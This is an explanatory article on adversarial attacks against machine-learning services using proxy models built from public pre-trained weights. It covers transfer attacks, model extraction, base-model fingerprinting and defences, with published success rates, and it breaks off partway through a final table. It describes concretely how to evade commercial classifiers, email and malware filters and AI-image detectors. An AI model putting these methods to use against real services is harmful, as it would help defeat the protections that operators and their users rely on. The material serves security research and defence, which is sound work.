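# Proxy models built from public pre-trained weights: attacks on production machine-learning services and the defences against them

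## What a proxy model is and why public weights supply one

A proxy model is a machine-learning model that an attacker fully controls and uses in place of a target model whose inner workings they can't access. The target usually runs on a commercial provider's servers, where customers send it inputs and get outputs back. The attacker develops an attack on the proxy, whose internals they can fully inspect, and then uses that attack against the service. Researchers also call a proxy a surrogate, substitute or extracted model. Attackers at first had to train a proxy, but now they can often download one because companies and universities publish the weights of large trained models.

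### Prediction services and what they return

A prediction service is a model behind a web interface. In the early services described in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a customer uploaded a data set, the provider trained a model on it, and the customer then sent queries and received predictions, often for a fee. The simplest prediction is a label, such as "spam" or "stop sign", while a language model returns text. Many services also return a score, or confidence value, for each possible label, which is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the label is right. Scores reveal much more about a model than labels do. Of the five services the paper compared, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned scores, and PredictionIO did not.

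With white-box access the attacker has the model itself. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, take the term to cover the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. With black-box access the attacker has at most the inputs and outputs. (Usage varies. Demontis's black-box attacker may not even send queries.)

The difference matters because computing gradients requires the model's weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. In training, the gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and calculates how fast the loss changes as each pixel of the input changes. This gradient shows which small changes to a picture would raise the loss most. Without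 the weights, an attacker could only estimate it by making small changes to the input and observing the scores, which takes many queries per picture.

Few developers train a model from scratch. They usually start with pre-trained weights, which are the published parameters of a model already trained on a large general data set, such as millions of photographs. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller data set for one task. The public model they start from is called the base model. A company's service and an attacker's proxy can both be built from a base model.

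### What attackers do with a proxy

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person, but a neural network labels the second as a yield sign. The attacker keeps the change within a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε, which is often the largest change allowed to any single pixel. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the example on a proxy and then applies it to the target.

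Model extraction means training a copy of a model on the answers a service gives to queries. Agreement, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same output, measures how good the copy is. Agreement depends on the inputs chosen, so Tramèr and colleagues measured it both on realistic test data and on points drawn evenly from the whole input space. An attacker might want a copy to avoid fees, to learn something about the training data, or to practise evading the original. Distillation is the general term for training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones.

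In data poisoning, the attacker places altered examples in the target's training data so that the trained model misbehaves, either on most inputs or on a few chosen ones. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training data. High confidence on a record may mean that the target trained on it, but some records are easy even for models that never saw them. The attacker therefore wants to compare the target's confidence with that of a reference model that never trained on the record.

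All of these attacks have prompted defences. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. A defence that stops only attackers who don't know about it offers little protection once it becomes known.

### The first attacks on commercial services

The simplest attack in Tramèr and colleagues recovers a logistic regression model by solving linear equations. The model takes an input x with d features and returns the confidence 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + β))), where the weights w and the offset β are secret. Inverting the outer function gives the value of w·x + β for each query, which is one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns. So d + 1 queries at random inputs will, with high probability, recover the whole model. This method does not work on decision trees, which pass an input through a chain of tests. For those, the researchers used the confidence values to tell paths through the tree apart,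 and searched until they had found the paths.

The researchers copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and two decision trees on BigML with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Each copy agreed with its original on every input tested. BigML's listed minimum price then ran from $0.10 to $5 per thousand queries, so copying the larger tree would have cost between about $0.40 and $20. Returning only labels, the obvious countermeasure, meant that extraction took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched their originals on over 99% of the input space for a variety of model types. The victim models were small, and the researchers had trained them in their own accounts. This method won't recover the billions of parameters of a current language model.

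Papernot and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker who sees only labels. They wanted a proxy whose class boundaries roughly matched the target's, and did not try to recover the target's parameters. Their target was a handwritten-digit classifier that MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, had trained for them on 50,000 images over 36 hours. It reached 94.97% accuracy, and they never learned what kind of network it was.

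They started one of their proxies with 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad, and trained it on the labels that the target gave these digits. For every image x in the set, they then added a new image, x + λ·sgn(J), where J is the gradient of the proxy's output for the label that the target had given x, and λ is a step size of 0.1. The proxy's output changes in these directions, so the target's labels for the new images help to locate the target's boundaries. Proxies trained on queries with random noise failed to learn. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds produced 6,400 images.

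The finished proxy classified only 67% of real test digits correctly. The researchers used it to perturb 10,000 test digits with ε = 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72% of them. A second proxy, built up from 150 real digits, raised this to 84.24%. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google, with logistic regression as the proxy, produced error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. Changes of 0.3 are plainly visible, though people could still read the digits.

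Doubling the number of images each round quickly increases the number of queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) applies the same method to other kinds of proxy and limits this growth. After σ normal rounds, the attacker creates new images from only κ randomly chosen existing ones per round. Over ρ rounds, starting from n images, this reduces the number of queries from n·2^ρ to n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ). With n = 100, ρ = 6, σ = 3 and κ = 200, the attacker needs 1,400 queries instead of 6,400.

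In a traffic-sign test by Papernot and colleagues, examples made with a 60.12% accurate proxy transferred at least as well as those made with 71.42% accurate proxies, so a proxy's accuracy on the task does not determine how well its examples transfer. They also concluded that the proxy's architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers, has limited influence. Their results could also mean that architecture matters more than this. Across nine architectures, the share of transferred examples that fooled a local target ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best proxy had the same architecture as the target.

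### Why an attack on one model works on another

Let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the proxy's loss and the target's loss at an input x. A small change δ to x raises the target's loss by about δ·g_T, the sum over all coordinates of the change times the slope. The attacker does not know g_T, so it maximises δ·g_S instead. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the best choice is δ = ε·sign(g_S), which moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the proxy's loss. The target's loss then rises by about ε·g_T·sign(g_S). An attacker with full access to the target would use sign(g_T) instead and raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in g_T.

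Suppose an input has four coordinates, with g_S = (3, −1, 2, 0.5), g_T = (2, −0.5, −1, 1) and ε = 0.1.

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step ε·sign(g_S) | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | |
| Slope of target's loss, g_T | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | |
| Gain in target's loss | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Gain with full access | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The proxy gets one of the four signs wrong, so the attacker gains 0.25 of a possible 0.45, or 56%. The same step gains 0.65 on the proxy itself, so success there is a poor predictor of success on the target. The sizes of the numbers in g_S don't affect the gain on the target, but their signs do. Each wrong sign reduces that gain by twice the amount the correct sign would have added, because the attacker loses that amount instead of gaining it.

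If p is the share of the target gradient's total absolute size that lies in coordinates where the signs agree (here 3.5 out of 4.5), the attacker keeps a fraction 2p − 1 of the full-access gain. At p = 0.5 the gain is zero. But a proxy only somewhat better than chance may be enough, because the gain adds up over all the coordinates, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

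Demontis and colleagues worked out this account for several ways of measuring the size of a change. When the budget limits straight-line distance, the fraction that the attacker keeps is exactly the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, 0.53 in the example. They call this gradient alignment. Their analysis also considers the size of the target's own gradient, which caps the damage from any proxy, and how much the proxy's loss varies when it is retrained on a fresh sample of data. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may be exploiting a quirk of one training run that the target does not share.

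Their main experiment used handwritten eights and nines. The target and proxy each trained on 5,900 images, with none in common, and the attacker sent no queries. Attacks did transfer better between better-aligned models. Regularisation penalises complexity during training and so produces a smoother function. Within each type of model, the more strongly regularised version was a better proxy and was also harder to attack as a target. Cutting the proxy's training data to a fifth made little difference. Results were similar on Android malware, where the attack could only add features to a program, to avoid breaking it. Both tasks had only two classes and used mostly small models, very unlike today's image networks. The comparisons of complexity hold only between models trained with the same algorithm.

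The first-order account is also incomplete, because it predicts that full access to the target allows the most damaging attack, yet in some of their own poisoning experiments the attack built on a proxy did more damage. The gradient at the starting point describes only the immediate neighbourhood. Real attacks take many steps and can get stuck on a jagged loss surface, while a smoother proxy lets them keep going. This is a problem for any defence that works by making the target's gradients useless to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues had already found that their attack evaded such defences, because the defences changed the target but not the proxy.

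Poisoning works the same way, but the gradient is harder to compute. The attacker wants to raise the target's loss on clean data after it trains on the poisoned set, so the gradient has to include how changing a poisoned example changes the trained weights. Demontis and colleagues found that the best proxy for poisoning was generally one regularised about as strongly as the target, and that smooth proxies had no general advantage. A poisoning attacker therefore has more to gain from knowing how the victim trains its model.

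### The routes in MITRE's catalogue

Security teams often describe these attacks using terms from *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, still updates. In its entry "Create Proxy AI Model", *ATLAS* describes a proxy as a way to "simulate complete access to the target model in a fully offline manner" and divides the technique by the proxy's source.

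An attacker can train a proxy from gathered artifacts: data, architectures or pre-trained models that resemble the target's. Palo Alto Networks did this in an exercise against its own malware-traffic detector, following a published paper and training on a similar data set. The proxy performed about as well as the production model, and the team then crafted traffic that evaded detection. An attacker can also query the service through its interface and use the answers as training labels for a copy, which is extraction in the sense above. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to write malicious emails that the real filter let through. A third option is to use a pre-trained model as it is. MITRE rates this route "feasible", a grade below the "demonstrated" it gives the other two.

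The attack has its own entry, *Black-Box Transfer*, in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. According to that entry, an attacker may use several proxies at once and, with access to the service, can test whether an adversarial example works and use the result to train the proxy further.

MITRE recommends that defenders publish little about the models they use and avoid releasing production models or close relatives of them. At the interface, a provider can withhold or round off scores, cap the number and rate of queries, and log inputs and outputs. It can also harden the target model with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels), ensembles of dissimilar models, or filters that clean up or reject suspicious inputs. MITRE adds that cleaning methods need testing against adaptive attackers, that query caps may not help against an attacker using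 an offline model, and that work done offline is hard to mitigate.

That last caveat applies fully to a downloaded model. The attacker doesn't need to query the service while preparing, so the company has no queries to cap or log and no scores to round. If the company fine-tuned someone else's published model, it also cannot recall those weights. It can still decline to disclose which model it started from and harden its own model against attack.

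### What published weights changed

Starting from public weights reduces the data and training an attacker needs, though by how much depends on the case. Papernot and colleagues designed their query method for attackers who had no large labelled data set and so could not train a proxy without it. With published weights, someone else has already done the training on such a data set. If the proxy needs adapting to the target's task, a modest number of examples may be enough.

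Attackers also need fewer queries for the same reason. An attacker who uses a public model unchanged needs no queries to build the proxy, so the first request the service receives can be the attack itself. An attacker who wants to copy the service can start from a model that already handles images or language, as happened with text services built on Google's public model BERT, and use queries only to learn what is particular to the target. Less skill is needed too, because downloading a model replaces choosing an architecture, generating useful training inputs and getting a network to learn from them, which was a research project in 2016.

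The target may also have started from the same weights. MITRE notes that companies commonly download an open model and tune it on a smaller private data set, and that attackers look for the models their victims use. On the first-order account, shared starting weights should help the attacker a good deal, because two models with a common ancestor are more likely to have gradients with the same signs than two models trained separately. Papernot's best proxy shared only an architecture with its target, while a proxy built from the target's base model also shares its parameters, or at least their starting values.

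These attacks can still fail. A public model may use different categories from the target's, and fine-tuning may have made the target very different from its base model. The attacker cannot compute how well the two models' gradients align without access to the target's, so the only way to test the attack is to send it. Still, trying now takes so few resources that some researchers build defences specifically against attackers who have only public models. Such attackers have the best chance against a service whose base model is known.

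## Attacking a classifier fine-tuned from a known public model

A company that fine-tunes a public base model to classify its own images, such as the faces of its staff, usually replaces the last layer with a new one that has an output for each category. It often freezes most of the copied layers, leaving their weights at the published values. Freezing reduces the computation and, above all, the data needed for training. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, built a classifier for 65 celebrities from VGG-Face, a public face-recognition model. With only ten photographs of each person, it reached 93.47% accuracy, while the same network trained from random weights did little better than guessing.

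Frozen layers also preserve the base model's weak points. Each layer of a network receives only the output of the layer before it. (In networks with shortcut connections, the same holds for blocks of layers.) If the company froze the first K layers, anyone who downloads the base model can compute exactly what the service computes up to layer K. Two images that produce the same values at layer K will therefore get the same answer from the service, however the company changed the later layers. Most transfer attacks rely on the proxy's gradients roughly matching the target's, but this proxy and its target compute the same function up to layer K.

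### Matching an internal representation

Let T_K(x) be the values of the neurons at layer K of the base model when the input is x. These values are the image's internal representation. The attacker picks a source image x_s to alter and a target image x_t from the class that the service should report, and then looks for an altered image x′ that solves

min D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

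Here D is the straight-line distance between the two representations, d measures how different the altered image looks from the source, and P is the perturbation budget. For d, Wang and colleagues used DSSIM, a score based on brightness, contrast and local structure that is 0 for identical images and at most 1. When they limited the straight-line distance between pixel values instead, attacks of similar strength left visible, tattoo-like patterns on the faces.

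To enforce the budget, they added a penalty λ·(max(d(x′, x_s) − P, 0))² to D. The penalty is zero until the image exceeds the budget. They then reduced the total over 2,000 gradient steps, which took about two minutes per image on one graphics card. All of this runs on the attacker's machine without querying the service.

The attack can succeed without a perfect match, which a small budget never allows. Suppose the company trained only the last layer, which gives class j the score w_j·T_K(x) + b_j, and suppose the target image's own class t outscores class j by a margin m_j. If the altered image's representation lies at distance D from the target's, class t's margin over class j on the altered image is at least m_j − D·‖w_t − w_j‖. The attack is therefore certain to work if D is smaller than m_j/‖w_t − w_j‖ for every other class j. The attacker can measure D but doesn't know the margins or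 the new weights.

This is a targeted attack, because the attacker chooses which wrong answer the classifier gives. For untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, Wang's team tried five target images from different classes and kept the altered image that came closest to its target.

They also tried a simpler attack, making ordinary adversarial examples against the base model's own labels and sending them to the fine-tuned classifier. Fewer than 0.3% fooled it, because such examples exploit the boundaries between classes in the base model's last layer, which the company has discarded.

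### Success rates and retraining

Wang and colleagues tested four tasks. For each task, they froze the number of layers that gave the best accuracy and assumed that the attacker knew this number. VGG16 and ResNet50 are public models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They measured attack success rates on 1,000 randomly chosen source images per task.

| Task | Base model | Frozen layers | Accuracy on clean images | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
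|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| 1,000 irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 flowers | ResNet50 | 0 of 50 | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Success falls as the company retrains more layers, but the tasks also differ in their images, base models and budgets, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of retraining. Varying the layer that the attack matches gives clearer evidence. On faces, matching at layer 13 or deeper worked at least 88.4% of the time, but matching at layer 10 or earlier hardly ever worked. Early layers represent lines and edges, and a small change can't give one face the edges of another. On traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and was lower at earlier and later layers. An attacker who doesn't know K can therefore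 start at the deepest layer and work backwards, using a few queries to check whether success is rising.

Retraining protects a classifier only if it moves the weights far enough from those of the public model. Wang's team followed the tutorials that Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK and Facebook's PyTorch offered to customers, and trained classifiers in which only the last layer was new. Targeted attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time on the Google classifier, 99.4% on the CNTK one and 88.0% on the PyTorch one. The PyTorch classifier had only two classes, ants and bees, so any error counted as a targeted success. The team then retrained every layer of it, as the tutorial also allowed, and the attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time. The tutorial's training was short and used small steps, so the weights barely changed. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, an overview by Rezaei and Liu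 (2019), likewise concludes that typical retraining leaves the copied layers close to the base model.

The researchers ran all these classifiers on their own machines and attacked no customer's model. They told the three companies about the results before publishing. By default, Google's tutorial and sample code froze every layer except the last, while Microsoft's retrained every layer.

A company with little data may not be able to retrain more layers without losing accuracy. With 50 photographs per person instead of 90, retraining two more layers of the face classifier cut its accuracy to 19.1%, compared with 97.69% when only the last layer was trained.

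Later attacks needed less information. *Headless Horseman* (2020) describes one that uses no information about the service's classes and lowered the accuracy of a small image classifier by over 40%. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* describes one that needs no target image, which matters for a face login because the attacker may have no photograph of anyone enrolled. Rezaei and Liu explain that the attacker crafts an image that drives one internal feature to a very large value. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the classifier probably picks the class with the largest weight on that feature. A last stage that checks whether the features form a natural pattern can block this attack.

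### Finding out which base model a service uses

These attacks assume the attacker knows the base model. If the company hasn't disclosed it, the attacker can test the likely candidates, and for common image tasks there are few good ones.

Wang and colleagues did this by using the optimisation above to make, for each candidate base model, an image whose representation just before the last layer, T(x), is all zeros. When only the last layer is new, the service's scores are W·T(x) + B, so if the guess is right, only the constant B remains and all the classes get similar scores. If the guess is wrong, the scores stay uneven. They measured the unevenness with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that runs from 0 (all equal) to 1.

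Across seven classifiers built from seven base models, correct guesses of the base model gave coefficients of at most 0.058, and wrong guesses gave at least 0.443. The method also distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 that share an architecture. However, it needs the classifier's scores, and it failed on the traffic-sign and flower classifiers, which had more than one retrained layer. The failure is still useful to an attacker because it suggests the representation attack will also do worse.

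An attacker can identify the base model even when the service withholds its scores and returns only the top label. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* ("teacher" is their word for the base model). They took an ordinary photograph and made a second, synthetic image with nearly the same representation in one candidate model. A service built on that candidate should give both images the same label, even if the second looks like noise. The attacker sends a number of such pairs for each candidate and picks the candidate whose pairs receive matching labels most often.

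They tried this on 126 classifiers built from seven public models with all the copied layers frozen. One pair per candidate identified the right base model 39.68% of the time, against 14% for a random guess. Five pairs raised this to 84.13%, ten to 95.24% and fifty to 100%. With seven candidates, ten pairs each take 140 queries and fifty pairs take 700. Unlike the attack itself, this step can leave odd images in the service's logs.

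The method is weaker when the true base model isn't among the candidates. It should then return no answer, but it wrongly named a candidate for 5 of 18 such classifiers. It made the same mistake for 5 of 36 classifiers that had no base model at all. Labels can also match by chance, especially when there are few classes. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues discarded all matches on the most frequent label and accepted a result only if at least seven matches remained. Every result that passed this test was correct. The method's accuracy generally fell as the company retrained more of the network, most steeply for networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales values using averages that change during retraining.

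### Defences and their cost in accuracy

The attack depends on fine detail in the altered image, so the simplest defence is to disturb the input. Wang and colleagues deleted random pixels, classified the image three times and took the majority answer. On face images, deleting about 40% of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.3%, but untargeted attacks still worked 92.47% of the time. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 98.55% to 91.4%. On iris images, deleting 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 51.93%. An adaptive attacker can also include random deletion while crafting the image, so that the attack still works after pixels are deleted.

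Their second defence retrains the whole network to move its representations away from the base model's. It minimises the usual classification loss subject to

Σ ‖|W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x))‖₂ > D_th

where S_K(x) is the service's own representation, the sum runs over the company's training images, and D_th is a threshold that the company chooses. The factor |W| multiplies each neuron's difference by the total size of its outgoing weights, so that the network can't meet the constraint by changing neurons that later layers ignore. On faces, targeted success fell to 30.87% and accuracy to 95.69%. On irises, accuracy actually rose, from 88.27% to 91.0%, while targeted success fell to 12.6%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time on both. Training the face classifier took two hours instead of a few minutes.

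Retraining a classifier to move its representations also makes its base model harder to identify. In a test, Chen and colleagues' method identified the base model of all 21 undefended classifiers but only 7 after this retraining, and average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.1%. Cropping and resizing each input instead left 13 identifiable and lowered average accuracy to 72.3%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, set out to stop untargeted attacks as well. They trained a separate checker for every pair of classes and pruned it by removing the connections those two classes hardly use. Each checker therefore differs from the base model and from the other checkers. The ordinary classifier first predicts a class. Five checkers, chosen at random from those trained on that class, then classify the image, and the service rejects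 it if any of them gives a different answer. They compared this defence with both earlier ones on a face task with 83 people.

| Defence | Faces: accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Signs: accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 43.5% | 95.2% |
| Random pixel deletion | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.9% |
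| Moving the representations | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 8.4% | 62.7% |
| Pairwise checkers | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 92.9% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

Only the checkers brought the success rate of untargeted attacks below 10%. They can reject an image but can't change its label, so the 6.5 points of accuracy lost on faces are correct answers that the service now withholds. Covering every pair among 83 people takes 3,403 checkers, and the time to classify an image on one processor core rose from 0.5 to about 2.1 seconds.

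The protection also weakens when the attacker knows about it. An attacker with exact copies of the pruned models raised the success rate of untargeted attacks on faces to 80.1%. One who knew the method but not how heavily each checker had been pruned reached 40.0%, almost five times the rate in the table. Wu and colleagues argue that choosing the checkers at random makes attacks even harder, and they conclude that the defence holds, but their results for untargeted attacks support that conclusion only weakly.

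### Services built on public encoders, 2025–2026

Companies now often build on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses. They keep the encoder, the part that turns an image into a representation, and add a small output stage, or head, for their own task. Many services can therefore share one public encoder. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a single perturbation, computed on the encoder alone, that disrupts several tasks.

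Retraining the encoder doesn't necessarily remove the vulnerability. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) built its attack using only the encoder of SAM, a public model that outlines objects in images. The attack outperformed earlier ones by up to 12.7% across tests that included services with a fully retrained encoder. That figure compares attacks, so it doesn't show how much protection the retraining gave.

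Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors of AI-generated images that use a frozen encoder. Their first attack used no model of the head and only pushed an image's representation away from its original value. It fooled detectors built on the encoders CLIP, Swin and DINOv2 in 50%, 51% and 28% of cases. The researchers then trained a substitute head on 20,000 real and generated images. This head placed each image's representation near that of the sentence "this image is real" or "this image is fake", and the attack moved the image's representation from one towards the other. With changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, success rose to 100%, 99% and 56%. Full access to the detector gave 100%, 100% and 62%, so hiding the head protected the detectors very little. The substitute head and the detector had the same training data,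 which favoured the attacker.

The low figures for DINOv2 don't make it safe for every service. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an image search that compares DINOv2 representations directly, with no trained head in between, so the attack only had to shift the representation. Changes of only 3/255 cut a standard measure of search quality from 84.46% to below 1%.

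Belousov and colleagues' defence also alters the input: it rounds each colour channel to a few levels, passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, and then blurs the result. They tested it on a DINOv2 classifier with 94.89% accuracy, giving the attacker full access to the head as well. Without the defence, their strongest attack, which optimises the image to survive resizing, rotation and noise, cut accuracy to 0.39%. With three levels and blurring, the classifier kept 79.55% accuracy under attack and 90.83% on clean images. Blurring alone lowered clean accuracy by the same amount, but the classifier kept only 69.72% under attack. With JPEG compression, it kept 2.75%. They also tested an adaptive attacker who rounds the image in the same way while crafting it, and they report that the defence held.

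## Public image classifiers tested against four commercial cloud services

Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu sell services that label the contents of any photograph. Unlike a classifier with frozen public layers, such a service may share no layers with any public model, and the attacker knows neither its architecture nor its training data. The attacker can still download a classifier trained on ImageNet, use it to make adversarial images with an ordinary transfer attack, and send them to the service. Published success rates range from about 3% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of attack algorithm, and some from how researchers count a success.

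### The Clarifai test of 2016

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried this on Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. They downloaded five ImageNet classifiers and sent Clarifai no queries while preparing. They then sent it 400 altered versions of 100 photographs, half of them made on a single proxy, VGG-16, and half on four proxies at once (an ensemble). To push an image x′ towards a chosen label t, they minimised

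−log(Σ αᵢ·pᵢ(x′))

where pᵢ(x′) is the probability that proxy i gives to label t, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. They reasoned that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool another one. In tests among the five downloaded models, images aimed at a label on one proxy got that label from another model at most 4% of the time. With four proxies, the fifth model gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time.

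Most of the untargeted images also fooled Clarifai. Of the targeted images, 57% of those made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on the ensemble got labels unrelated to the picture. Only 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images got labels close to the target label. For example, a picture of a pug altered to be classified as "sea lion" was labelled "sea seal" and "ocean".

The ensemble images were also altered more, by a root mean square of about 31 brightness levels out of 255 compared with 24, so the extra proxies may not explain the whole improvement. The researchers judged by eye whether Clarifai's labels fitted, so their percentages are hard to compare with those from other studies.

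### Deciding whether an attack worked

An ImageNet classifier picks one label from a list of 1,000, so it's easy to see whether an attack changed the answer. A commercial service returns several labels, each with its own score. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a baseball that Amazon's service labelled "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three are right, but a test based only on the top label would record an error. The service's labels also come from a different list. If the proxy's data set has a class called "weapon", the service may return "gun" or "knife", and an exact comparison would count a correct answer as a successful attack.

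To deal with the mismatch, Mao's team went through the labels that each service gave to unaltered pictures of each class c and picked out the acceptable ones, a set they call M_c. To deal with the multiple answers, they ignored labels below a minimum score σ. They set σ to 50% for Google and Amazon and to 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. A response P, which is a set of labels l with scores s, then matches class c if

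(l, s) ∈ P for some l ∈ M_c with s > σ.

The misclassification rate is the share of altered images for which the service's response doesn't match the original class. The matching rate is the share for which the response matches the wrong class the proxy assigned. For example, if the proxy labels an altered image of a baseball "orange", and the service returns "sports" at 80% and "fruit" at 60%, the image counts as matched, because "fruit" is acceptable for an orange. It doesn't count as misclassified, because "sports" is acceptable for a baseball.

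Both rates depend on the hand-made lists. If a list leaves out acceptable labels, the misclassification rate comes out too high and the matching rate too low, while a list that accepts too many labels has the opposite effect. The misclassification rate also includes any pictures that the service would have got wrong without an attack. The matching rate isn't quite a targeted success rate, because with most of the algorithms the attacker didn't choose which wrong label to aim for.

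### Success rates on the four platforms

Mao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition (Amazon), Aliyun (Alibaba) and Baidu Cloud. The tasks were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female, which Google's service didn't offer. For each task, they altered 200 photographs under 180 settings. Each setting combined one of nine attack algorithms with a choice of proxy architecture, depth, training data and pre-training. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 brightness levels out of 255. They admit this leaves some visible noise and describe the experiment as a stress test.

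The averages below cover the 162 settings with ResNet proxies, and show what an attacker could expect from a setting picked at random.

| | Google | AWS | Baidu | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: misclassification rate | 23.2% | 7.1% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| Objects: matching rate | 10.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Women classified as men | – | 2.8% | 6.9% | 8.2% |
| Men classified as women | – | 3.6% | 11.7% | 4.9% |

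These are poor results for the attacker. They are also not a ranking of the services' security, and Mao's team warn against reading them as one. A lower minimum score keeps more labels in the response, so an image is less likely to count as misclassified and more likely to count as matched. Aliyun's figures appear to fit this pattern, but Baidu's don't, even though both services use the same minimum.

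### Attack algorithm and choice of proxy

The researchers fitted a linear regression, which gives each choice a fixed effect in percentage points. For objects, the platform alone accounted for 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding the attack algorithm and the proxy's training raised this to about 90%, with nearly all of the increase coming from the algorithm.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, was the best choice overall. It takes the single step ε·sign(g_S). PGD, which takes the same kind of step repeatedly within the same budget, did worse, and the CW attack, which searches for a small change that is just enough to fool the proxy, did worse still. The first three rows of the table below are estimates obtained by adding up the fitted effects, while the last row was measured directly.

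| Misclassification rate for objects | Google | AWS | Baidu | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, ResNet trained from scratch | 19% | 3% | 15% | 2% |
| FGSM, ResNet trained from scratch | 31% | 15% | 27% | 14% |
| FGSM, pre-trained VGG-16 | 45% | 29% | 42% | 30% |
| Random noise that fooled the proxy | 39.1% | 16.5% | 36.7% | 25.4% |

An attacker who used FGSM with a downloaded VGG-16 could expect to succeed on roughly 30% to 45% of images on every platform. CW's changes are tiny, so its 19% success rate on Google may include some images that Google's service misclassifies even without an attack.

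The most awkward result is that random noise, which uses no gradient, did better than FGSM on a ResNet. The researchers randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 times per image until the proxy gave a wrong answer. FGSM changes pixels by the same amount, so part of its success may come from the quantity of noise. The comparison favours random noise, though, because selecting images that fool the proxy also selects photographs that are easy to misclassify. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found random noise much less effective than gradient attacks between their downloaded models.

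Mao's team concluded, more narrowly, that the misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the overall size of the change (its straight-line, or L₂, distance) and a much weaker one with the largest change to any single pixel value. This also helps explain why CW, which keeps the overall change small, transferred so badly.

Pre-training the proxies had surprisingly little effect on the attacks. For objects, the pre-trained ResNets kept their public weights in every layer but the last and were about 5% more accurate than ResNets trained from scratch on about 4,000 photographs. But using them lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. For gender, the researchers retrained every layer, and pre-training raised both rates by 1 to 2 points. In Papernot's traffic-sign test, too, a more accurate proxy was not much better for attacking.

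Among ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, depth made no difference on object classification, but the shallowest did best on gender classification. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version beat the 11-layer one by 7.8 points, but the 13- and 19-layer versions did no better than the 11-layer one. Mao's team take this to mean that a medium depth works best. Since there was only one public set of weights for each depth, the result could also be specific to VGG-16.

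They compared their results with six findings from laboratory studies:

| Laboratory finding | On the commercial services |
|---|---|
| Untargeted attacks transfer easily, targeted ones almost never | Partly held: the matching rate was low but above zero everywhere |
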